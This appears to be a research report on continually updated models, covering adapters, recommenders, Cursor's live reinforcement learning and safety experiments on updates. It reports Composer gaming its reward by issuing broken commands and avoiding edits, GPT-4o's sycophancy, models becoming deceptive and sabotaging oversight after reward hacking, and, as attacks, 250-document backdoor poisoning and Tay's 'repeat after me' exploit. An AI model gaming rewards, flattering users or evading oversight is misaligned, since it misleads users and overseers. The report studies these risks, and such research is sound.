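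*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) adds the information in a document to a model. It imitates a slower method called context distillation, in which a model answers questions with a document in view, and a copy of the model then trains to give the same answers without the document. *Doc-to-LoRA* trains a hypernetwork with 309 million weights to produce the resulting adapter directly. The hypernetwork runs the document through the frozen language model and turns the model's internal activity at each layer into an adapter in under a second.

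The Doc-to-LoRA paper measured how well a 2-billion-weight model answered questions from the adapter alone, as a share of its score with the text in view. The model reached 82.5 percent on SQuAD, which asks about short passages, and 86 percent on 2WikiMultihopQA, which uses longer documents. On 2WikiMultihopQA, context distillation with 25 practice questions took nearly eight minutes per document and reached only 75 percent. On two other long-document tests, MultiFieldQA and QASPER, Doc-to-LoRA reached only about 50 percent.

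In a simpler test, Doc-to-LoRA had to find a four-digit number hidden in filler text. It succeeded almost every time in texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although its training texts had at most 256 tokens. This shows it can handle long inputs, but storing one number is much easier than storing the contents of a report.

The adapters also interfered with the model's existing knowledge. When Charakorn and colleagues gave the hypernetwork only the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked the model the SQuAD questions without their passages, the score fell from 0.201 to 0.096. Context distillation on the same sentence caused no such drop. The researchers suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document, because all its training questions were. Adding unrelated questions to the training data might fix this.

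For a growing dataset, the bigger problem is handling thousands of adapters. Doc-to-LoRA splits long documents into chunks of about 8,000 tokens, and each chunk enlarges the adapter by adding 8 to its rank, the width of its thin matrices. A million tokens would need a rank of about 1,000, and the adapter would no longer be small. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) say that storing a separate adapter for each document in a stream is unsustainable. They combine the hypernetwork's internal representations of several documents, which the hypernetwork then turns into a single adapter of fixed rank. This works better than merging finished adapters, but an adapter of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of information.

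*vSFT* (2026) lists further uses for generated adapters, such as teaching a model a code repository or a skill, or having an agent revise its weights after spoken or written feedback from a supervisor. The speed of all these uses depends on a hypernetwork trained for one particular language model. To train theirs, Charakorn and colleagues used about 900 million tokens of text, with ten questions for most documents, and ran 100,000 training steps on eight processors. They trained additional hypernetworks for other language models, so a developer who replaces the base model should expect to repeat this training.

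### Learning from context and stored notes

The quickest way to give a language model new information is to put it in the context, the text that the model reads before it answers. But a context window of a million tokens holds only one fifteen-millionth of the Apertus dataset, and in the Doc-to-LoRA experiments, reading 128,000 tokens took more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory even for a small model.

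*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay, argues that context and notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write short memories that stay in its context and longer documentation that it can search. In the essay's rough calculation, a task needs half of a million-token context window, which leaves 500,000 tokens for memories. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of memories per task, that space lasts 50 days. By then a new model may be out that can compress the old notes and perhaps has a larger window.

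The essay distinguishes having the right information, which notes supply, from being more capable, which comes with the next model. It attributes the poor quality of current memory systems to the difficulty of writing good notes. The model has to work out what a fresh copy of itself would not know and how that copy would react to the notes. Developers could train this skill by scoring a model on how well later copies perform when using its notes.

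A commenter on the essay objects that looking things up isn't the same as learning a skill. A model can read the rules of chess and play, but reading more games will not make it as good as the best human players. The commenter expects the same limit in any specialised work whose skills nobody can usefully write down. The essay's author replies that a model could write down its mistakes after every game, and a new copy with those notes would play better. Neither tested this. They disagree about how far such improvement would go, which determines whether a developer could use notes to replace retraining or only to postpone it.

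The experiments on adapters give some indirect evidence. The model answered factual questions more accurately with a document in context than with a generated adapter. For skills, the adapter did better. In the Text-to-LoRA tests, three worked examples in the prompt left the score on school mathematics problems at 40.9, while an adapter trained on that kind of problem raised it to 53.5. This comparison is unfair to context because three examples are far fewer than a full training set.

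TabPFN is the best evidence that learning from context need not be shallow. It adapts to a new table without changing any weights, and it outperforms models trained on that table for hours. But its developers pretrained it specifically for this kind of learning, on problems that software can generate without limit. Nobody has an equally good source of practice problems for learning an unfamiliar profession from notes. The commenter accepts that learning from context could be enough in principle, and doubts only that current language models are on course for it.

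*Dynamic Evaluation*, an article on Gwern.net, describes a method that falls between putting data in the model's context and training on it. After the model predicts a stretch of text, the software takes a gradient step on that text, then moves on to the next. The article tentatively suggests that the gains in past work were comparable to making the model ten times larger, and that a model that learns this way might need far less context. By the compute rule, each stretch of text takes about three times as much computation as reading alone. Each user would also need separate changed weights, and the changes could cause forgetting, as any update can.

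### Training on less of the data

A developer can keep training time constant by training on the same number of tokens, however many are available. The simplest way is to draw a random sample. In a linear model with p features and n examples, limited data adds an error of about p/n times the unavoidable noise. With 100 features, a sample of 100,000 examples adds about 0.1 percent, so training on a billion examples would reduce the error very little.

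Training on a sample of the data hurts language models more. At the rates estimated from the Chinchilla runs, using a random tenth of the data makes the part of the loss due to limited data about 1.9 to 2.3 times as large. Rare facts are the most likely to be missed, since a fact that appears in one document has a 10 percent chance of being in the sample.

Choosing the data carefully can make up for much of this, as Öncel and colleagues found with their small filtered set. But selection also takes computing, because something has to read each document to judge it. Scoring 15 trillion tokens with a model of 100 million weights takes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly one two-thousandth of the computing needed to train a 70-billion-weight model on all of them. About 150 H100s could do it in ten hours at the *Deep Ignorance* speed. Scoring each document once, when it arrives, spreads the work out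 further. If the developer instead scores everything with the 70-billion-weight model, selection takes a third as much computing as training on all the data. Some selection methods also look for text that the current model predicts poorly, and those scores go out of date as the model changes.

Dataset distillation goes further and replaces the data with a small artificial set. In *Dataset Distillation* (2018), Wang, Zhu and colleagues compressed 60,000 images of handwritten digits into ten artificial images. A network trained on those ten reached about 94 percent accuracy, compared with 99 percent for the full dataset. The images worked much less well for networks with different starting weights. Producing them also required a slow process of repeated training with the whole original dataset, so only later runs are fast. Recognising ten digits is also a much simpler task than learning from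 trillions of words.

### What each method keeps fixed

All of these methods save time by leaving something unchanged that full retraining could improve.

| Method | What stays fixed | What happens as data grows |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive least squares | The features and the linear form of the model | The cost of each new example stays the same |
| Analytic continual learning | Every layer except the last | The cost of each new example stays the same, but the features may stop being suitable |
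| TabPFN | All the weights | Each pass takes time that rises with the square of the number of rows |
| Generated adapters | The base model and the hypernetwork | Adapters accumulate, or compete for space in a merged one |
| Context and notes | All the weights | The context fills up, and the model must search its notes |
| Selection and distillation | The amount of data in each training run | More of the data goes unused, and choosing or compressing it takes more work |

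## Deployed systems that are updated every few hours or days

Recommendation systems choose which videos, products or advertisements to show each user, and some have trained on live data for years. Their datasets grow with every click, so operators update the models incrementally, sometimes every few minutes, rather than retraining on the full dataset each time. At least one company now also trains language models on data from live use, with a few hours between releases.

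### From a click to new weights

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, describe a recommendation system that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built for frequent updates. Most of its weights are embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a single user, video or other item. The remaining weights, called dense weights, form an ordinary neural network that turns embeddings into a prediction, such as the chance of a click. The system learns from a click in five steps:

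1. When the system shows a user something, it records the features, meaning the data behind its prediction. When the user reacts, it records the reaction separately. Both records carry the same key.
2. A program called the joiner matches the two records to make a training example. A user may buy a product days after first seeing it, so the joiner keeps older features on disk.
3. The software drops many of the examples in which the user did nothing, because they far outnumber the rest. It later corrects the predictions for this.
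4. Training machines read the examples as they arrive and adjust their own copy of the weights.
5. About once a minute, the system copies the changed embeddings to the serving machines, which go on answering requests during the copy.

The whole model takes up several terabytes, too much to copy every minute, but few embeddings change in that time. Liu and colleagues give an example of 100,000 changed embeddings with 1,024 numbers each, or about 400 megabytes. The dense weights change more slowly, so Monolith copies them once a day, when traffic is low. Predictions therefore combine fresh embeddings with dense weights up to a day old, and the team saw no noticeable loss from this.

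The design also avoids much of the forgetting problem. A click changes the embeddings of one user and one video and leaves millions of others unchanged, whereas a language model uses the same weights for many facts. Monolith also deletes embeddings that have been inactive for a set time and never creates them for items that appear only a few times. A recommender loses little when it deletes the embedding of a user who left years ago, but people expect a language model to retain old facts.

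Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of frequent updates using a week of public advertising data. They trained a model on the first five days, then updated it at different intervals over the last two, testing it on each new stretch of data before training on that stretch. They scored the model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one.

| Update interval | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
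|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 percent | 79.42 percent |
| 1 hour | 79.78 percent | 79.44 percent |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 percent | 79.43 percent |

Updating every five hours captured about two thirds of the gain from updating every 30 minutes, and going from hourly to half-hourly updates added almost nothing. But in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC by 14 to 18 percent on each of seven days, compared with about half a percent in the simulation. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference or say how often they retrained the comparison model. If that model was badly out of date, the live figure overstates how much minute-by-minute updates improve on daily ones.

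### Recommenders in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems use larger models and still update them often. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a recommender that releases new weights every ten minutes. Each update takes tens of minutes to produce, so several must be in progress at once. The weights in use have usually learned from events less than an hour old.

Other operators update daily. *TubiFM* (2026) reports that a video streaming service's model is retrained each day on recent viewing. Each run starts from an existing checkpoint, which keeps it under 120,000 steps without hurting performance. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender built on a language model and trained daily on the same day's user behaviour. That model is too slow and expensive to answer live requests, so it prepares candidate recommendations in advance, and a faster system combines them with its own.

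*Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) describes a system that is updated at two intervals. Once a day, the operator trains all the weights on a single day's data. During the day, the operator freezes the dense part of the model that represents users and updates only the embedding tables. The paper calls the daily run "full-model training" because it trains all the weights, but it doesn't use all the data, so it isn't full retraining in the sense of the claim.

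For very large recommenders, sending updated weights can take so long that users' behaviour changes before the update arrives. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) reports that sending even a selected part of the changes took more than 14 minutes over a fast data-centre network. It also cites industry studies in which a five-minute delay measurably worsened predictions. Sending only the largest changes saves time but can miss small ones that matter, such as those reflecting the start of a new trend.

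Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, continuously trains its advertising model for a service with more than 400 million daily users. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company handles live sales broadcasts, where the products on offer can change within minutes. The model picks an advertisement by generating a short code for it. Every minute, separate software recomputes each broadcast's code from what the seller is doing and offering, without changing the model's weights. This change alone raised revenue by 1.7 percent compared with fixed codes.

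The system trains alongside this, alternating ordinary training on logged behaviour with short bursts of reinforcement learning on its own suggestions, partly to prevent catastrophic forgetting. In a test lasting several weeks on 10 percent of traffic, the complete system earned 16.1 percent more than the one it replaced. The two systems differ in design as well as in training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from frequent weight updates. Ye and colleagues also don't say how often new weights reach users.

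These recommenders support the second reading of the retraining claim, that a model can be updated incrementally in hours, and their datasets grow constantly. But they are a favourable case, because users' interests change quickly, every reaction automatically supplies a label, and most of the weights each concern a single user or item.

### Language models that learn from their users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains two kinds of language model on its users' reactions. The first, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025).

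Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25 percent. Reinforcement learning therefore teaches the model to stay silent when a suggestion would probably annoy the user. The real reward is more complicated, since it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

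The calculation behind each training step assumes that the suggestions came from the current weights. Each step changes the weights, so Cursor has to release the new checkpoint and collect data from people using it before the next step. This took 1.5 to 2 hours, during which 25 to 33 million requests arrive on average. More processors would not remove this wait, because each step depends on how users react to the checkpoint from the previous one.

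The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If the volume of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The improvement came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that users didn't want. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the model learned much about programming.

Cursor's second model, Composer, is an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes releasing a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Each cycle converts billions of tokens from user interactions into rewards, then uses them to adjust all the model's weights. Before release, the team checks for significant regressions with several sets of tests, including the company's own CursorBench.

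In live comparisons, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response delays fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many checkpoints these improvements took.

They do report that the model twice learned to exploit its reward:

- Composer has to issue commands in a fixed format to read files or run programs. The training software originally discarded examples with an invalid command. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, so that the failures wouldn't count. The team fixed this by treating broken commands as bad outcomes.
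- Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Monitoring showed that it was editing less and less, and the team changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of cheating more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when the work isn't done. The argument holds only when users can tell whether the work was done well. A programmer quickly notices an agent that keeps asking questions, but may not notice a security flaw in code that runs. The problem is worse for general assistants, whose users often ask because they don't know the answer.

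Composer's fast updates also depend on short tasks. Users currently react within about an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours before anyone looks at the result. Feedback would then arrive later, so each update cycle would take longer. The updates also start from a model that another company spent a long time pretraining. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, versions 2 and 2.5 both build on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

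The large laboratories seem to work more slowly. *Transformer* reported in January 2026 that frontier models were still frozen after deployment, but that report is nine months old, and laboratories don't announce every change. Laboratories can still use user reactions to train a later version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train an update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had made five major updates to that model in about a year.

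| System | What the operator updates | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Monolith | Embeddings | About a minute (dense weights daily) |
| Gryphon-v2 | The model in use | 10 minutes |
| Cursor Tab | The model in use | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer | All the weights | 5 hours at best |
| TubiFM | The model in use | 1 day |
| GPT-4o, 2024 to 2025 | Post-training | Over 2 months on average |

### Two failures after release

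The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model flatter its users, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. The model praised poor ideas, encouraged anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this, though each had looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on user ratings, which tend to favor agreeable answers. This and other new rewards weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check.

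The update went through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested for flattery, and OpenAI decided to rely on the results of the automated tests and the user comparison.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier weights, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem and about five to complete the rollback, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI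 rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the rollback followed widespread complaints from users.

If OpenAI had deployed a new checkpoint every five hours, it would have deployed about 14 more before recognising the problem. Each would have started from the weights of a model that already flattered users, and learned from ratings that rewarded the flattery. The company would then have had to discard all these checkpoints and exclude the ratings from later training.

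In this case training caused the failure, and changing the instructions reduced it. A badly worded system prompt can also cause a failure by itself, since it changes the model's behaviour in every conversation at once. An operator can tell whether training or the prompt is the cause by running the new weights with the old instructions. The cause affects how long the repair takes, because an operator can replace a prompt quickly, while OpenAI needed a day to replace the weights safely. Stored memories of past conversations are another possible cause. OpenAI found that they made the flattery worse in some cases, and restoring old weights doesn't delete them.

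People often blame learning for the behavior of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 after user studies and stress tests. Within a day, Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) attributes the messages to a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that the company had overlooked, but does not identify the vulnerability.

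The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016) reports that users could write "repeat after me" and Microsoft's chatbot Tay would post whatever followed, which a program can do without learning anything. Microsoft expected Tay to improve through conversation but didn't say in its statement whether any weights had changed, so Tay is poor evidence about the dangers of weight updates. It is better evidence about control over releases, because Microsoft accidentally put the bot back on Twitter during testing a week later and it began posting again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

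| Failure | Cause | Time to detection | Time to rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Combined changes in training | About 3 days | About 5 days from the start of the release |
| Tay | Attack on a vulnerability | Within about a day | Taken offline within about a day, with no earlier version restored |

Both failures were obvious to the public, which is probably why both companies explained them. A company has little reason to publish a regression that only its own staff noticed, and can't publish one that nobody noticed. The detection times in the table are therefore a poor guide to how long a less visible fault would last. Reports of success have a similar bias, since nearly all the figures on live updates come from the operators that built the systems.

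### Testing on live traffic

Most operators release an important change in stages. They first run automated tests on the new checkpoint, then give it to a small random share of users while the rest keep the old one. If the comparison, known as an A/B test, looks good, they extend the release to everyone. They keep the old checkpoint so they can go back to it.

The number of users that a comparison needs depends on the size of the effect. A common rule for each of the two groups is

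n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average rate of the outcome in the two groups and d is the difference to detect. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Suppose dissatisfied messages fall from 10 percent of conversations to 9.69 percent, a relative drop like Composer's. Detecting this takes about 145,000 conversations in each group, which a popular product can collect in hours. If a serious harm doubles from one conversation in 100,000 to two, detection takes about 2.4 million in each group. Someone also has to recognise the harm when it happens. OpenAI's comparison counted ratings and usage, on which a flattering model does well.

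Some effects take time to appear, no matter how many users there are. The TubiFM comparisons ran for a week and Kuaishou's for several weeks, while both companies kept updating their models. Operators can't use comparisons this long to approve each checkpoint before release. The comparisons test the updating process as a whole, and an operator who relies on them assumes that the next checkpoint will resemble the earlier ones. Automated tests are the main safeguard against a single bad checkpoint reaching users.

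Staged release also conflicts with the way Cursor trains Tab, because each training step needs user reactions to the newest weights. If a step needs all the requests that arrive in two hours, collecting them from 5 percent of users would take 40 hours. Staged release would therefore make updates much slower, unless the developer accepted noisier training or trained on reactions to older weights.

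After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI kept its live comparisons but relied on them less when deciding whether to release a model. It said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good, give more weight to testers' impressions, add tests for flattery, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Several of these measures require people to spend time with each version, which is hard to fit into a five-hour update cycle.

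### Going back to full retraining

Saved checkpoints protect against hardware failure as well as bad updates. Monolith saves its training weights only once a day. Liu and colleagues estimate that with the weights spread over 1,000 machines, one machine would fail every ten days, and each failure would lose a day's learning for about 15,000 of 15 million users. They saw almost no effect on quality. Undoing a gradual change that has built up over weeks is much harder than restoring one machine's share of the weights, because the operator may not know which checkpoint was the last good one.

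This is one reason to combine frequent updates with occasional full retraining. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a teaching chapter on AI systems that handle personal data, describes the combination as common practice, with full retraining monthly or yearly and smaller updates for urgent changes, but gives no figures for how many organisations work this way. It argues that a model built from scratch can avoid biases that accumulate over many updates. It also recommends keeping a record of every version, so that an operator can trace what changed and restore an earlier one.

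Netflix pretrains its recommendation model from scratch every month and fine-tunes it every day, according to a summary in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies. The daily runs also add new titles to the list of items the model can recommend. ByteDance makes full passes over historical data when its engineers change a model's design and can't carry over the old weights. At both companies, frequent updates keep the model current between full retrainings, and neither reports doing a full retraining every few hours.

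## Experiments on how updates change a model's safety

Unlike a video recommender, an assistant is trained to refuse some requests, and later training can weaken those refusals, so the order of training matters. Öncel and colleagues recommend updating a model before post-training, which puts the safety training last. Cursor keeps training a finished assistant, so the newest data comes last. The experiments on refusals also start from finished assistants, so their results apply most directly to updates like Cursor's.

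### Losing refusals through harmless training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that training on ordinary data can make a model less safe. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, such as malware and fraud, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answer got the worst score. After one pass of training on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, the rate rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally raised it more. A deliberate attacker needs far less data, since training on ten openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 88.8 percent.

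In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in newer models. They trained the models on as few as 100 random examples from Alpaca for five passes, or 25 training steps. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely. These figures aren't comparable with the 2023 ones because they count every unsafe answer, not only the worst.

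| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), adapter | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), adapter | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

More safety training beforehand gave little protection. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on another 10,000 refusals, which reduced its unsafe answers to zero, but training on 100 harmless examples then raised them to 59.6 percent. Choosing the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with safety training helped somewhat. After training on those, the original Llama answered 52.7 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 76.2 percent after training on a random selection.

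The training was harsh, however, and Llama's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 68.6 to 55.0. A developer would probably reject the update for that reason alone. But Qwen's score fell by less than five points while its unsafe answers rose to 64 percent, so a developer who tested only general abilities could miss the problem.

Guo and colleagues think that the damaged model still detects harmful requests but no longer refuses them as a result. Starting every answer with an apology restored many refusals without any training, which supports their view. In the Llama with 10,000 extra refusals, it cut unsafe answers from 59.6 to 2.1 percent. Copying the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97 percent of the lost preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence, because that state almost determines the next word, whatever caused the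 damage. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same split between detecting and refusing in models that process speech. Training on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of attacks from single digits to as much as 87 percent.

Adapters don't reliably protect safety either. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training an adapter on GSM8K's school maths problems substantially weakened the safety of two models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The type of training may matter more. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compares training methods on 15 measures, including safety and factual accuracy. Training on example answers changed the models most and fastest. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers still changed them, but much less. This is encouraging for updates like Composer's, which use reinforcement learning,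 but Composer's rewards come from users' reactions and are harder to verify than a maths answer.

Even a small loss matters if it recurs. If each update removed 1 percent of the model's remaining refusals, the model would keep only 37 percent of its original refusals after 100 updates, or about six weeks at one update every ten hours. The first update would remove about three refusals on a test of 330 requests, which a developer could easily mistake for chance.

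### Bad answers in one subject

Training on bad answers in one subject can make a model behave badly in others. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with other subjects. They generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write a set of correct answers and a set of incorrect ones. They then trained copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked them 44 unrelated questions. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. The models trained on correct answers showed no such change. Subtly wrong answers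 did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for developers who rely on filters to catch bad data, because subtle errors are harder to detect.

The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. In another experiment, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious. This result is directly relevant to live training because Cursor's Composer has twice learned to exploit its reward, although nobody has reported such wider effects in Composer.

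Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad advice. They found a pattern they call a "toxic persona", which was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Their explanation for the misalignment is that training on bad advice strengthens a character the model had already learned to imitate from its pretraining text.

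Studies disagree on whether ordinary human writing can cause emergent misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the text most closely linked to such characters and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers generated from the same content did. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that training on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site also caused it. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some.

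The data's format could explain the difference, since the chemistry data also consisted of questions and answers. If so, a monthly update on web pages carries less of this risk than an update on conversations between a model and its users. None of these experiments compared the two directly.

The training method and the size of the model also matter. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found a strong effect in the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 when it was trained with small adapters, but the effect fell close to zero as the adapter grew and was almost absent in smaller Qwen2.5 models. Small adapters did the most harm in that study,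 but in the refusal experiments by Guo and colleagues, adapters did less harm than training all the weights, so a developer can't assume that changing fewer weights is safer in every respect.

### Traits that pass through generated data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that such text can pass a trait to a model trained on it, even if the text never mentions the trait. They instructed one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained another model on only those numbers, and it sometimes showed the same obsession. They called this subliminal learning, and found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5.

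Nobody reading the numbers could have spotted the trait, so ordinary filtering would not have removed it. If an undesirable habit passed between models in the same way, a developer who went back to older weights could reproduce the flaw by training them on text the flawed checkpoint had written, so the developer would have to discard that text too.

It is unclear how widely subliminal learning occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common type of adapter, in the open models it studies. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation holds for GPT-4o. If it does, subliminal learning is less of a risk for developers who train all the weights.

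### A small, fixed number of poisoned documents

Data poisoning means planting text in a training set to change what the model learns. One goal is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from random weights to test how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights and trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every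 model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent, so an ordinary safety test, which doesn't include the trigger, would miss the attack.

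Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment depended on what fraction of the training answers was wrong. Good data can reduce the effect of careless mistakes, but it did little to weaken a backdoor. One likely reason is that the trigger appears nowhere in the clean data, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it.

The finding means that an attacker does not need to plant more documents as a dataset grows, even though there are more places to plant them. The risk is greater when training data comes from users, because anyone with an account can contribute. It would be hard to notice 250 contributions on a service with millions of users, and a developer who updates the model every few hours has little time to inspect new data.

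The results don't apply directly to every system that learns from users. The fixed number of 250 comes from experiments with poisoned documents, which contain the exact text that the attacker wants the model to produce. Cursor's Tab learns from whether people accept its suggestions, and influencing it that way could take many more attempts, or fewer. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work that attacked models through human ratings, so learning from ratings isn't inherently safe either.

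The gibberish backdoor is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training. When they continued training a poisoned model on clean data alone, a different backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. A long series of clean updates might eventually remove a backdoor, but an attacker who kept adding poisoned data might renew it. No public experiment appears to have tested poisoning that continues across many updates.

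### Agents that learn from their own work

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the training data, but an agent that learns while it works produces its own. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied several such agents in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. Some changed their weights, and others only kept notes.

In Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Shao and colleagues ran it for 200 steps on two versions of Qwen2.5 and tested the models' safety every ten steps. The share of safe answers gradually fell during training, although the researchers saw nothing openly harmful in the training problems. Another agent learned to operate a computer by practising the tasks it had failed. After this practice, it stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing websites.

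Text memory also weakened safety, with no change to the weights. A coding agent built on a 480-billion-weight Qwen3 model worked through a set of software problems for three rounds and recorded the strategies that worked. With these notes in its context, it refused 54.4 percent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 percent. The share of attacks that fully succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent, so the agent often accepted a request but failed to produce working harmful code.

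The decline in a simulated customer service agent was more sudden. Its behaviour stayed stable for about 50 rounds of conversation. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety score had fallen sharply. This was one simulation with ten test questions, but in it a single rewarded mistake changed the agent's later behaviour. Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models hand-written memories that rewarded similar shortcuts. Several of the models acted against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60 percent of cases, while none did so without the memories.

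*SEABench* (2026), a later test for agents that revise their own memory and files, criticises the earlier work for using existing benchmarks and short sequences of tasks. Deployed agents may accumulate notes for months, and a long record could strengthen a bad habit or correct it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes simulations by Lam and colleagues in which an agent's behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions. The survey treats that number as a rough order of magnitude because it depends on how varied the agent's experiences are.

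### Three ways values might change after release

The forum essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes three ways an agent's goals and values could change while people use it, beyond the loss of refusals.

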